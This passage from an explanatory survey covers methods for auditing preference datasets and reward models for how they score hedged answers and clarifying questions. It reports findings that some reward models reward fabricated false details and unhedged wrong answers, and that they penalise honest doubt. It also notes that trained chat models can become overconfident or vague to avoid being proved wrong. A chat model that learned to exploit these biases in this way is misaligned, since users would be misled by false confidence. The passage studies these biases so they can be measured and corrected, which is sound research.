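Because each dataset had its own autoencoder, the "clarifying questions" features in HH-RLHF and LMArena are different features with similar names. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues wrote 12 shared descriptions, such as giving an answer or suggestions without asking a clarifying question, and expressing uncertainty or lack of knowledge instead of giving specific information. GPT-5-mini marked which response fitted each description better in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. The researchers then calculated win-rate changes as before, leaving out any feature that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

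Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine datasets like these for training, and the combined data can give contradictory signals that cancel out or affect the model unpredictably. Auditing each source separately can therefore miss what a model learns about clarifying questions from the combined data, while averaging over the combined data can hide a strong penalty in one source.

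Common descriptions solve the problem of comparing unlike features, but they reintroduce an AI marker, and markers can disagree, as *Feedback Forensics* found for confidence. They also make discovery less automatic, since someone has to choose the 12 descriptions. The sensible order is to find candidate behaviours with the autoencoder and then measure the interesting ones with fixed definitions.

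### How reliable the estimates are

To check whether the features depended on chance, Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF from different random starting points. Both learned a feature for asking clarifying questions instead of giving substantive advice. Repeating the whole process with a different embedding model also produced close matches for most of the examples they show. Responses in this dataset therefore do seem to differ in whether they ask a question instead of answering.

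The distinction between asking questions and expressing uncertainty was less stable. One version of the feature contrasted a concrete answer with "follow-up or clarifying questions", while its match from the other embedding model contrasted an answer with "expressing confusion or asking for clarification". An auditor who wants to measure a separate penalty for each behaviour therefore can't rely on the autoencoder to separate them. The researchers also matched features by their descriptions and didn't report whether the win-rate changes agreed, so the checks are better evidence that the behaviour exists than of how large its penalty is.

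A feature can predict choices without causing them. The October 2025 preprint by Movva, Milli and colleagues listed how many features "affect preference" in each dataset, and the 2026 version changed this to "predict preference". In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a value of −34%, although 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that users had asked about things like outfits for a formal event and received a lecture on renting clothes. The annotators were probably rejecting an irrelevant answer. Clarifying questions could lose for the same reason if models asked them mostly on prompts that were already clear.

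As the researchers point out, a model can learn a pattern whether or not it is causal. A reward model trained on those pairs may give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability, even when the user asks about it, and one trained on pairs with unnecessary clarifying questions may penalize necessary ones too. The correlation is therefore a useful warning about training, even where it is weak evidence of what labellers value. Movva's team changed labels to alter what a reward model learned about refusals, but did not do the same for questions.

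For HH-RLHF, the features also leave out most of what determines the labels. Together they predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.789 for a reward model trained on the same data. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which B won, so guessing gives 0.5. The features therefore captured only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing (0.087 of 0.289), compared with 93% on LMArena. The most detailed results about asking come from the dataset that the features explain worst, and a reward model trained on it could penalise questions more or less than the +7% suggests, or under different conditions.

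The autoencoder's input includes the two responses but not the prompt, so its features can't distinguish a question about an ambiguous request from a question about a clear one. Suppose 30% of the HH-RLHF pairs behind the +7% had prompts that warranted a question. If labellers preferred the question 62% of the time on those prompts and 40% of the time on the others, the overall win rate for questions would still be about 46.5%.

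Leaving out the prompt made little difference on average. Adding information about how the responses related to it raised the average AUC across the datasets by less than 0.01. On HH-RLHF the gain was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674, so the prompt probably affects which response labellers prefer there.

An auditor can correct for this after the feature has turned up. If w is 1 for prompts that warrant a question and 0 for the rest, the regression becomes

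P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + δzw + θw + γℓ)))

The feature's effect is β on clear prompts and β + δ on prompts that warrant a question. Someone still has to judge whether each prompt warrants a question, but only for the pairs in which the feature is active.

The choice of data also makes warranted questions harder to find. Movva's team removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to show which response is correct. This would probably exclude the request about the highest-paid football player and many others where a wrong guess about the user's meaning leads to a plainly wrong answer. It would also exclude factual hedges.

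Rare behaviours may not get their own feature. With 32 features and four active per pair, an average feature is active in one pair out of eight. Clarifying questions that appear in 2% of pairs could easily end up inside a broader feature about directness. Using 128 features on Community Alignment raised the number of distinct features from 24 to 72, although the additional ones didn't improve prediction. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour may accept some duplicate features to get finer detail.

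### Inverse Constitutional AI

A language model can also propose explanations for the labels directly. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with the labels and look for the constitution that best reproduces them:

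choose c to maximise agreement(original labels, labels from an AI judge that follows c), with at most n principles in c

The algorithm shows a language model one pair at a time, along with the label, and prompts it to propose principles that would explain the choice. Many proposals are nearly identical, so the algorithm groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and marks which response it favours, or that it isn't relevant. The algorithm drops principles that hurt agreement with the labels or are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

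The method works well when the labels follow firm rules. In a test with invented rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, 30 pairs were enough to produce constitutions that improved an AI judge's agreement with the labels. A harder test used reversed human labels from AlpacaEval, a dataset of general requests. A judge following a constitution produced from 324 pairs agreed with 61% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 34% for a judge without one.

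Principles are useful for clarifying questions because they can include a condition, such as "choose the response that asks a question if the request is ambiguous", which the response-only features can't express. But the 10% cut-off could easily remove such a principle. If one response asks a question and the other doesn't in 24% of pairs, and 30% of those pairs have ambiguous prompts, the principle is relevant to only about 7% of the data.

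The ranking also tends to miss weak preferences. If a principle favouring direct advice applies to 24% of pairs and matches the recorded preference in 53.5% of those, its net agreement is less than 2 points. In a sample of 65 pairs, the size Findeis and colleagues used in their main AlpacaEval test, only about 16 would have one response that asks a question and one that gives direct advice. Direct advice would be expected to win eight of these, and questions seven or eight. Reliably distinguishing 53.5% from 50% requires roughly 1,600 such pairs, so an audit would need a much larger sample and a lower cut-off.

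Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. After they controlled for length and for the same method's other features, 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' features in one regression, the totals fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI still did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, and each method contributed features that the other lacked. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI tended to be broad, such as directly answering the user's question with specifics. A principle like that may capture a penalty on clarifying questions without mentioning them.

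### Testing the pattern against a trained model

Neither method checks whether a pattern in the data leads to the expected change after training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026) does check this. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, but applies it to the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the model processes each text. This gives about 65,000 features, which the paper groups into 814 clusters of features that tend to be active together. The preference data is Dolci, from the Olmo 3 project, with 259,842 usable pairs in which the chosen responses came from a larger model than the rejected ones.

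One of their tests looks for preferences that depend on the prompt. For each pair, it measures how much more strongly a cluster of features appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one. It then compares the average for one type of prompt with the average for all others:

Δ = average difference on prompts of this type − average difference on other prompts

If the prompts are ambiguous requests and the response features represent clarifying questions, a positive Δ means that the data favours questions more on ambiguous prompts than on others, though it may still penalise them there. For example, if the average is −0.10 on ambiguous prompts and −0.30 on the rest, Δ is +0.20 even though the data penalises questions on both. An audit should therefore report both averages as well as Δ.

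Ambiguous requests might not form a cluster. In most of the clusters that Bhalla and colleagues describe, the prompts share a subject, such as speculative physics or taboo fiction, whereas ambiguous requests can be about anything and share only that they leave out needed information. An auditor could select the ambiguous prompts separately and use the rest of the test unchanged.

The other test starts from a cluster of response features and looks for the parts of the dataset that favour or penalise it. It groups pairs by the concepts in both responses, ignoring which one was chosen, so that the choice can't influence the grouping. It keeps only effects with the same sign in both halves of the data. This could reveal, for example, that chosen responses ask clarifying questions more often than rejected ones in travel planning, but less often in coding.

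The researchers then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The response-based test's predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9), while the prompt-based test's predictions explained 58%. Many of the prompt clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. A penalty that exists only on ambiguous prompts would be harder to predict for the same reason.

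Even so, a small part of the data can change a model's behaviour. In a separate experiment, the team taught the model a chosen trait by rewriting the responses to 5% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data and generating new response pairs for 5% of the prompts in the preference data. One trait was overconfidence, and the training increased it. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two stages, but it suggests auditors shouldn't dismiss a penalty on hedges just because few pairs contain them.

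Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop the model from learning unwanted behaviours. One method, reward shaping, subtracts a multiple of a feature's score from the reward during training. An auditor who found a penalty on clarifying questions could instead add enough reward to offset it. The results suggest that this would be easier for a general penalty than for one that depends on the prompt. Reward shaping restored many of the refusals of harmful requests that DPO had removed. But when the team targeted four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, only one of them, inventing links to sensitive resources, showed a statistically reliable reduction, even with the best intervention for each.

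The interventions often had side effects on related behaviours. Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, frequently changed the model's use of tables and emojis. Adding reward for clarifying questions could likewise make a model hedge more, particularly if the feature used to detect questions also responds to expressed confusion, as one of the HH-RLHF features did.

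## Measuring how reward models score hedged answers

A reward model can score any response an auditor writes, so it allows a cleaner test than counts and regressions, which are limited to the responses in a preference dataset. The auditor can add "I'm not sure, but I think" to the start of an answer and measure how far the reward falls. Hedges suit this test because they leave the answer itself unchanged, whereas a clarifying question replaces the answer and so changes several things at once.

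### Controlled pairs

A controlled pair is two responses to one prompt, written to differ only in the behaviour being tested. For the football request, the pair might be "It's Cristiano Ronaldo" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Cristiano Ronaldo". If a reward model scored them 3.1 and 1.9, the hedge would have lowered the score by 1.2 points, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the hedged version would have a 23% chance of being preferred.

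A single pair may be a fluke, so auditors average over many. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a reward model's bias towards an attribute A as

R(A) = average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ is a response with the attribute, and y₀ is the same response without it. If A is hedging, a negative R(A) means the reward model penalizes hedging.

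A penalty isn't necessarily a mistake, so Wang and colleagues add a second measurement, J(A). This is the share of pairs in which a judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their study) prefers the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. They call an attribute a bias when the reward model favours it (R(A) > 0) and the judge doesn't (J(A) < 0.5). For an unjustified penalty, R(A) is below 0 and J(A) is above 0.5. An AI judge may also penalise hedges, however, and the test would then miss the fault that both models share. Auditors can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and checking whether the reward model penalises doubt about wrong answers.

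### Checking that only the hedge changed

There are two ways to write the pairs. A fixed phrase in front of every answer gives exact control but can sound unnatural. A language model can work the hedge into an existing response more naturally, but it may also change other things.

Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies and prompted them to make the smallest possible edit. They then checked the rewritten responses with GPT-5 mini, which found the attribute in at least 91% of them for 16 of the 17 attributes tested. It also graded how well each pair isolated the attribute, and most pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10. A language model that was shown pairs without being told the attribute usually identified it correctly. The researchers accepted a bias only if it appeared with at least two of the three rewriters, in case one of them had made a systematic error.

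An auditor who uses this procedure to test hedges should change the rewriting instructions. The default instructions required rewriters to keep the original's style and tone, but a hedge is partly a matter of tone. A rewriter that followed them strictly might add so little doubt that the reward model's score barely changed.

Rewriting can also change the reward for reasons unrelated to the hedge, for example by tidying up an awkward sentence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by rewriting twice, a method called RATE. For hedges, a language model would add the hedge to a response and then remove it from the result. The auditor would compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both versions had the same incidental changes from rewriting.

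### An early test on capital cities

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues ran a simple version of the test on reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They used 183 question–answer pairs, with questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", and 30 common answer openings, such as "I think it's". They also asked 25 people whether they would rely on an answer with openings like these or look it up.

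| Opening | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Added certainty ("I'm certain it's") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Added uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") | −1.86 | 10% |

Plain openings score about 5.9 points higher than uncertain ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large gives the plain version a 99.7% chance of being preferred.

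Doubt probably accounts for only part of the drop in score. Adding certainty also lowered the score by 3.2 points, more than half the drop from adding doubt, although people relied on certain and plain openings about equally. The reward model may give lower scores for any unnecessary words before the answer. The 2.7-point gap between the uncertain and certain openings is a fairer estimate of the penalty on doubt, and it still gives the certain version a 94% chance of being preferred.

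The test also doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones, and the paper doesn't make clear whether each response went on to name a capital. If the responses named the right capital, the plain version deserved the highest score. The results therefore show that one reward model applied a large penalty, but not that the penalty was a fault.

### Right and wrong answers, with and without a hedge

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, filled that gap. They gave five reward models right and wrong answers to about 27,000 questions, each in a plain and a hedged version. The plain version was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged one began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the added uncertainty, the rewards should follow the order

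r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A reward model should score unhedged correct answers highest, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and unhedged wrong answers lowest.

Three of the reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The others were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

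| Reward model | Plain right answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Drop in points | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 | 13% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 | 5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 22.6 | 26% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 | 34% |

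The percentages are simple averages over the four benchmarks, and the accuracy for plain right answers is the accuracy for hedged ones plus the reported drop. On average, hedging the right answer lowered a reward model's accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, a hedged right answer scored lower than a plain wrong one more often than it scored higher. A chat model trained on these rewards would often earn a higher reward for a plain wrong answer than for a hedged right one.

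All five models also generally scored wrong answers higher without a hedge. The only exception among the 20 combinations was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time. This may be partly because reward models mistake some wrong answers for right ones, which don't need a hedge. But Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the right answer higher in about 73% of comparisons and preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in only 5%, so it must have penalised many hedges on answers it had correctly ranked as worse.

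The OpenAssistant model's accuracy on plain answers was no better than guessing, so hedging could not lower it much, and the small drop is not evidence that the model tolerates hedging. The same model had shown a very large penalty on questions about capital cities. A single figure for a reward model's hedging penalty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions and wording used to measure it.

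The hedge in this test was also fairly strong. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" 8% of the time, "I think it's" 44% and "I'm fairly certain it's" 64%. Reward models might not penalize the milder phrases, and a chat model could express doubt quite well with those alone, so an audit should cover hedges from mild to strong.

Length may also be a confounder, because the hedge adds seven words. Fein and colleagues found that the four newer models gave lower scores to long-winded maths solutions. However, those solutions were about 300 words longer than the concise ones, and the OpenAssistant model favoured long solutions but still penalised hedges. An auditor can test for a length effect with a neutral opening of the same length as the hedge, such as "Here is my response to your question:". If this opening lowers the score as much as the hedge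 does, the reward model is penalising the extra words.

Results like these are easier to compare across models as win rates than as average reward differences, because reward models use different scales. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between a chosen and a rejected response was 2.8 points for the AllenAI model and 10.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. A two-point penalty on hedging would cancel most of that gap for the AllenAI model, but less than a fifth of it for the Skywork model.

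### Stated confidence scores

An assistant can also express doubt with a number or a label, such as "Confidence: 3 out of 10". In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached confidence scores from 0 to 10 to responses and found that reward models used for PPO favoured responses with high confidence scores, whatever their quality. They link this to the overconfidence that chat models express after preference training. They reduced this overconfidence in two ways, by including confidence scores in the reward model's training data and by adjusting each reward during PPO based on how it compared with a running average of past rewards.

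Stated confidence is a useful addition to the hedge test because the auditor can change the level of confidence without changing the sentence. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favoured particular numbers on numeric confidence scales, so they used "low", "medium" and "high" instead. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model gave the correct answer the highest reward and which label it preferred on that answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 0 would mean that the preferred label was unrelated to whether the model had picked the right answer.

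The correlations ranged from almost 0 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the best-placed confidence labels but also one of the largest score drops from hedging. A reward model can evidently contain some information about which answers deserve confidence and still penalise nearly every hedge. An audit therefore needs to measure both the average penalty and how much it shrinks when the answer is doubtful.

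### Why vague answers can win

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tend to score vague answers above specific ones, although a penalty on uncertainty might be expected to extend to vagueness. They tested four reward models on 100 research questions about language processing, each with a specific answer and a vague one. The models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Because the questions needed expertise, three of the researchers provided the human judgements, so the judges knew what the study was looking for. Even so, it is hard to justify scoring the less informative answer higher on questions like these.

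The researchers' definition of "vague" mostly explains this. They told the rewriter to make a response broader and more general, touching on many aspects of the topic without explaining any of them. They didn't ask it to express doubt. A vague response to the football request might be "Pay in football reflects salaries, bonuses, endorsements and image rights, and differs widely between leagues." This doesn't answer the question, but its claims are true and it contains no admission of ignorance. A hedged response such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Cristiano Ronaldo" gives a specific answer and openly marks the doubt.

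A reward model that reacts to surface features can easily favour a vague response and penalise a hedged one. The vague response looks comprehensive, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that labellers punish vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. The hedge adds words that often accompany bad answers and say nothing about the subject.

Formatting may also have raised the vague answers' scores. In the researchers' published example, the vague response is a list of eight labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose. The same reward models preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs written to test structure. Their apparent preference for vagueness could therefore partly be a preference for lists, even though the rewriting was meant to change only vagueness.

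The two findings come from different reward models, although both studies included some from Skywork. If one reward model had both biases, a chat model trained on it could be vague to avoid being proved wrong, and would have no incentive to admit doubt. An auditor who counted vagueness as hedging would average the reward for vagueness with the penalty for admitting doubt, and might conclude that the reward model was neutral.

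### Searching for biases automatically

All of these tests start from a behaviour that someone thought to check. Wang and colleagues built their formula into a search that proposes its own. For prompts on 20 topics, they collected responses from six open language models and scored them with Skywork-Llama-8B. Another language model looked at the scored responses and suggested attributes that were more common among the high-scoring ones. The program then repeated a cycle:

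1. Rewrite responses to add each attribute, and measure R(A) and J(A).
2. Keep the attributes that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least.
3. Ask a language model for variations on the survivors, and start again.

After five rounds, the researchers tested the remaining candidate biases on new prompts. They ended up with 17 candidates from seven of the topics, and ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

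Some of the preferences the search found were bizarre. On questions about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The search started from a response that happened to contain a typing error, then tested spelling mistakes and repeated words, which both lowered the reward, before testing extra spaces.

A result about invented events is more relevant to hedging. Users asked about plausible events that had never happened, so a good response would state that they couldn't be confirmed. The search found that the reward model tended to favour unsourced quotations from officials. The researchers then designed a broader test, adding specific false details to responses. This raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the version with the false details only 16% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 2.52-point advantage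 corresponds to a 93% chance of the fabricated version being preferred.

None of the 17 candidates is a simple preference for unhedged answers, but the search could easily have missed one. When the researchers planted artificial biases in a reward model, the program detected them best if many of the sampled responses had the relevant attribute and many lacked it. Chat models seldom hedge unprompted, so the program would have had few hedged responses to learn from. It also looks for attributes that the reward model favours, so it would have to describe a penalty on hedging as a preference for the opposite, such as "states doubtful claims as facts". When researchers already suspect a particular bias, such as one against hedging, testing for it directly takes less work and is more reliable.

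### Comparing a reward model with its training data

A reward model might penalise hedges because its labellers did, or it might have exaggerated their mild preference. The remedy depends on which is true, but win rates on controlled pairs can't distinguish the two. Suppose labellers prefer the plain version in 60% of pairs that differ only in the hedge. A reward model that learns this preference perfectly will score the hedged version 0.41 points lower in every pair, so the plain version will win 100% of the time. The auditor therefore has to compare the size of the reward gap with the labellers' odds.

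Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, offer a way to do this, which they call a feature imprint. They label each response for a set of features and fit

r(response) = c + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each prompt has its own constant c, which absorbs whatever the two responses have in common. The imprint β is how many points a feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

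They fitted this to two OpenAssistant reward models, using the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's *Helpful and Harmless* data and 19 features labelled by GPT-4 Turbo. One model had been trained on three other datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without Anthropic's data and +2.09 in the model trained with it, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Comparing the models indicates which preferences a dataset adds and which were already present.

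The method would work for hedges if the auditor added one feature for hedging and one for accuracy. Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels c and leaves an equation with the same form as the regression Sharma and colleagues fitted to human choices. If the reward model was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, the two sets of coefficients are also on the same scale. In that case, if a hedge has a coefficient of −0.2 in the labellers' choices and an imprint of −1.5 in the reward model, the model has exaggerated the labellers' preference, unless its imprint was already −1.5 before it was trained on their data.

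Small differences between the coefficients may be noise, because the reward model trained on Anthropic's data disagreed with 26% of the human labels, and GPT-4 Turbo couldn't separate the two responses on helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs.

Zhou and colleagues examined both a reward model and the four datasets it was trained on, so their figures allow a rough version of this check. In the data, hedged responses won 8% less often than responses with added certainty. If that means win rates of 46% and 54%, the corresponding reward gap is 0.16. The reward model's gap on questions about capital cities was 2.7, about 17 times as large. The model seems likely to exaggerate the penalty on hedging in its training data, although short answers about capitals are not typical of that data.

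The safest way to check whether reward models exaggerate a human preference is to compare their choices with people's choices on the same controlled pairs, because a feature decides more of the choices when it is the only difference between two responses. In a sample of the data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, labellers chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one was structured. The reward models chose it in 89.5% of controlled pairs, but people who judged those pairs chose it about as often. Exaggeration does happen, though. Across all five features in that study, the features' correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12, while their correlation with the reward models' choices averaged +0.36.

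### When a penalty on hedging is right

A reward model should penalise some hedges. If hedging never lowered the score of a right answer and raised the score of a wrong one, a chat model trained on those scores would learn to hedge everything, and users could no longer tell its doubtful answers from its solid ones.

Zhou and colleagues designed a game that gives a simple rule for when to penalize hedging. Players saw an AI's answer to a trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1 point, and looking it up scored 0. For simplicity, suppose that people always rely on plain answers and always look up hedged ones. If an answer is right with probability p, the plain version is worth p − (1 − p) points on average and the hedged version is worth 0, so the plain version is better whenever p is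 above 0.5.

With higher stakes the threshold rises. If relying on a wrong answer loses L points, the plain version is better only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer without hedging only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A reward model should therefore penalise a hedge on the capital of France but reward one on a drug dose that the assistant has an 80% chance of getting right.

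The formula treats each answer separately, but people also learn how far to trust an assistant. In longer games of 50 rounds, Zhou and colleagues made the AI confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds for one group, and needlessly hesitant five times for another. Players did worse with the hesitant AI at first, making good decisions in 66% of those rounds, compared with 76% for players with the overconfident AI. In the remaining rounds, the AI's confidence was accurate for both groups, and players who had started with the hesitant AI made good decisions 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had started with the overconfident one. The groups had 25 people each, which is small, but the result is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher than the formula gives.

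In Fein and colleagues' results, the penalty on hedging depends worryingly little on whether the reward model can identify the right answer. They separated the questions on which each model ranked the plain answers correctly from those on which it didn't. When a model can't identify the right answer, there is no good reason for it to score a plain statement of that answer above a hedged one. Yet on MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't. The AllenAI model did much better on PlausibleQA, where the figure fell from 85% to 24%, but on the other three benchmarks it still preferred the plain version at least 82% of the time when it had ranked the answers incorrectly.

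## Measuring how reward models and AI judges score clarifying questions

A clarifying question is harder to test than a hedge because it usually replaces the answer. Changing "Joe Burrow, at $55 million a year" to "Do you mean soccer or American football?" adds a question and removes a name and a salary. Replacing a typical chat response with a question would also remove several paragraphs of detail. If the reward falls, any of those changes could be responsible.

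Automatic searches for biases can easily miss a penalty on clarifying questions. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits and steered their search away from attributes that would need major changes, and replacing an answer with a question is a major change. A search like this finding no penalty is therefore no evidence that the reward model tolerates questions.

### A test with four cells

Since the two responses can't be made alike, the auditor can keep both fixed and change the prompt instead. "Who is the highest paid football player?" is ambiguous and "Who is the highest paid NFL player?" is clear, and the same question or the same answer can follow either. Two prompts and two responses give four cells. For each type of prompt, the auditor calculates the average reward gap

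G = average of [r(x, answer) − r(x, question)]

and then the difference between the two gaps

D = G(clear) − G(ambiguous)

A positive G means the answer scores higher than the clarifying question. D measures how far ambiguity shifts the reward towards the question. If the reward model scores long responses higher, that bias adds the same amount to both gaps and cancels out of D.

The table gives invented rewards for two reward models.

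| Reward model | Prompt | Answer | Question | Gap (G) | Chance that the question is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to ambiguity | Clear | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 7% |
| Responds to ambiguity | Ambiguous | 2.3 | 3.0 | −0.7 | 67% |
| Penalises all questions | Clear | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 10% |
| Penalises all questions | Ambiguous | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 12% |

On the clear prompt, both models correctly score the answer higher than the question, by similar margins. D is 3.3 for the first model but only 0.2 for the second, which penalises a needed question almost as heavily as a pointless one. An auditor should still report both gaps, because a third model with gaps of 5.3 and 2.0 would also have a D of 3.3, yet a question on the ambiguous prompt would lose 88% of the time.

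Rewards for different prompts can't be compared directly, so the table doesn't show that ambiguity raised the first model's score for the question by 1.4 points.

The result also depends on which answer the clarifying question is compared with. A reward model that treats "football" as soccer might score the question higher than the answer "Joe Burrow" but lower than "Cristiano Ronaldo". The auditor should test an answer for each reading and give the most weight to the one the chat model would guess, because the question has to outscore that answer during training.

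One football request isn't enough evidence, so the test needs many prompts. If D varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, 400 ambiguous prompts, each paired with its clear version, give a standard error of 3/√400, or 0.15. That is easily small enough to separate the two models in the table, but too large to tell whether the second model's 0.2 differs from zero.

### Finding ambiguous prompts and their clear versions

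AmbigQA, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, contains suitable prompts. Its annotators marked which questions were ambiguous and rewrote each of those into several specific ones. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films, so adding the year makes the question clear without changing its subject. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used a random sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, and they had 2,460 rewrites in total, or about 4.3 each.

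If more than half of ordinary searches count as ambiguous, many of them can't warrant a clarifying question, and a reward model that prefers a direct answer on those prompts may be right. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a model should ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. Because the rule requires reliable answers, the label depends on the chat model. For example, if the model knows nothing about the 1999 film, asking which Annie the user meant may achieve nothing.

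A test built entirely on AmbigQA would also cover only a less common kind of unclear request, factual questions with two or three meanings. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 prompts from five benchmarks. Only 1.87% had several interpretations ("What is a transformer?"), while 18.27% lacked essential information ("What is the best team in the league?").

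In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) offer a way to cover the more common case. They start with a complete exam question and have a language model remove or blur details that the answer depends on. One original describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis from his heart tracing. The degraded version mentions only a patient with chest pain. The original can serve as the clear prompt and the degraded version as the ambiguous one. The same process produces a checklist of the missing details, which helps in judging whether a clarifying question asks for the right information.

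### Separating the question from the missing answer

In the football example, the answer and the question are both seven words long, so length can't explain the gap. But chat models seldom answer in seven words, so the auditor should also test a fuller answer of perhaps 150 words. If the gap is 0.3 points with the short answer and 2.0 with the long one, most of the larger penalty comes from length or detail.

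D cancels a preference for length only if the preference is equally strong on clear and ambiguous prompts, and it may not be. Wang and colleagues found that their reward model strongly preferred lists on requests for how-to guides but not on a broad mixture of prompts. Repeating the test with both answer lengths would show whether the preference for length differs between clear and ambiguous prompts.

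A question joined to a provisional answer gives a more direct check. For example, the assistant could respond "Joe Burrow, at $55 million a year. Or did you mean soccer?" Calling this combined response "both", the auditor can split the gap into two parts:

r(answer) − r(question) = [r(answer) − r(both)] + [r(both) − r(question)]

The first bracket is the drop in score from adding a question to an answer, and the second is the drop from then leaving the answer out. On the ambiguous prompt, the invented model that penalises all questions gives the answer 3.6 and the question 1.6, a gap of 2.0. If the combined response scores 3.5, adding the question lowers the score by 0.1 and leaving out the answer lowers it by 1.9. If the combined response scores 2.0, the drops are 1.6 and 0.4.

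These two results would have very different effects on training. In the first case, a chat model could learn to give its best guess and then check it, which works well for questions about football salaries but badly for booking flights. In the second, it would learn to avoid asking questions even when they don't inconvenience the user.

The added question has to be about what the request means, not a follow-up such as "Would you like to know about other players?" The auditor could also test "Joe Burrow, if you mean American football", which states the assumption without asking a question. If this scores as low as the combined response, the penalty is for expressing doubt rather than for asking a question.

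Studies differ in how they classify responses that both give an answer and ask a clarifying question, which makes their results hard to compare. Su and Cardie count such a response as both an answer and a clarifying question. Other researchers count a response as clarifying only if it contains no answer. With that definition, an estimate of the penalty on clarifying questions also includes the penalty for leaving out the answer.

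### Good questions and bad ones

A low score for a question may be deserved even on an ambiguous prompt, because the question may be useless. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains models to ask about software tasks, scores questions for whether they are redundant, repetitive, answerable by the user and relevant to the task. Three of these criteria suggest bad questions for the football request:

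- "Are you asking about pay?" is redundant.
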